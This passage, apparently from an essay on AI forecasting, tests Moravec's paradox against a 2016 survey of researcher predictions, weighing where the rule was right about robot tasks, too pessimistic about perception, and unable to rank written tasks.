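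We can check that rule against the 2016 list, because Moravec had published the basic idea 28 years earlier. Someone who applied it would have expected AI to succeed at the Putnam contest well before folding laundry, an order the surveyed researchers got wrong. They would also have been right that the three robot tasks would not be among the early successes, but too pessimistic about perception. Three of the ten tasks that AI had achieved by early 2023 were grouping unfamiliar images, transcribing speech in noisy places and showing a filmed scene from a new angle. The rule also can't be used to predict which of two written tasks, such as a legal argument and a research proposal, would prove harder, because both are about equally recent in evolutionary terms.
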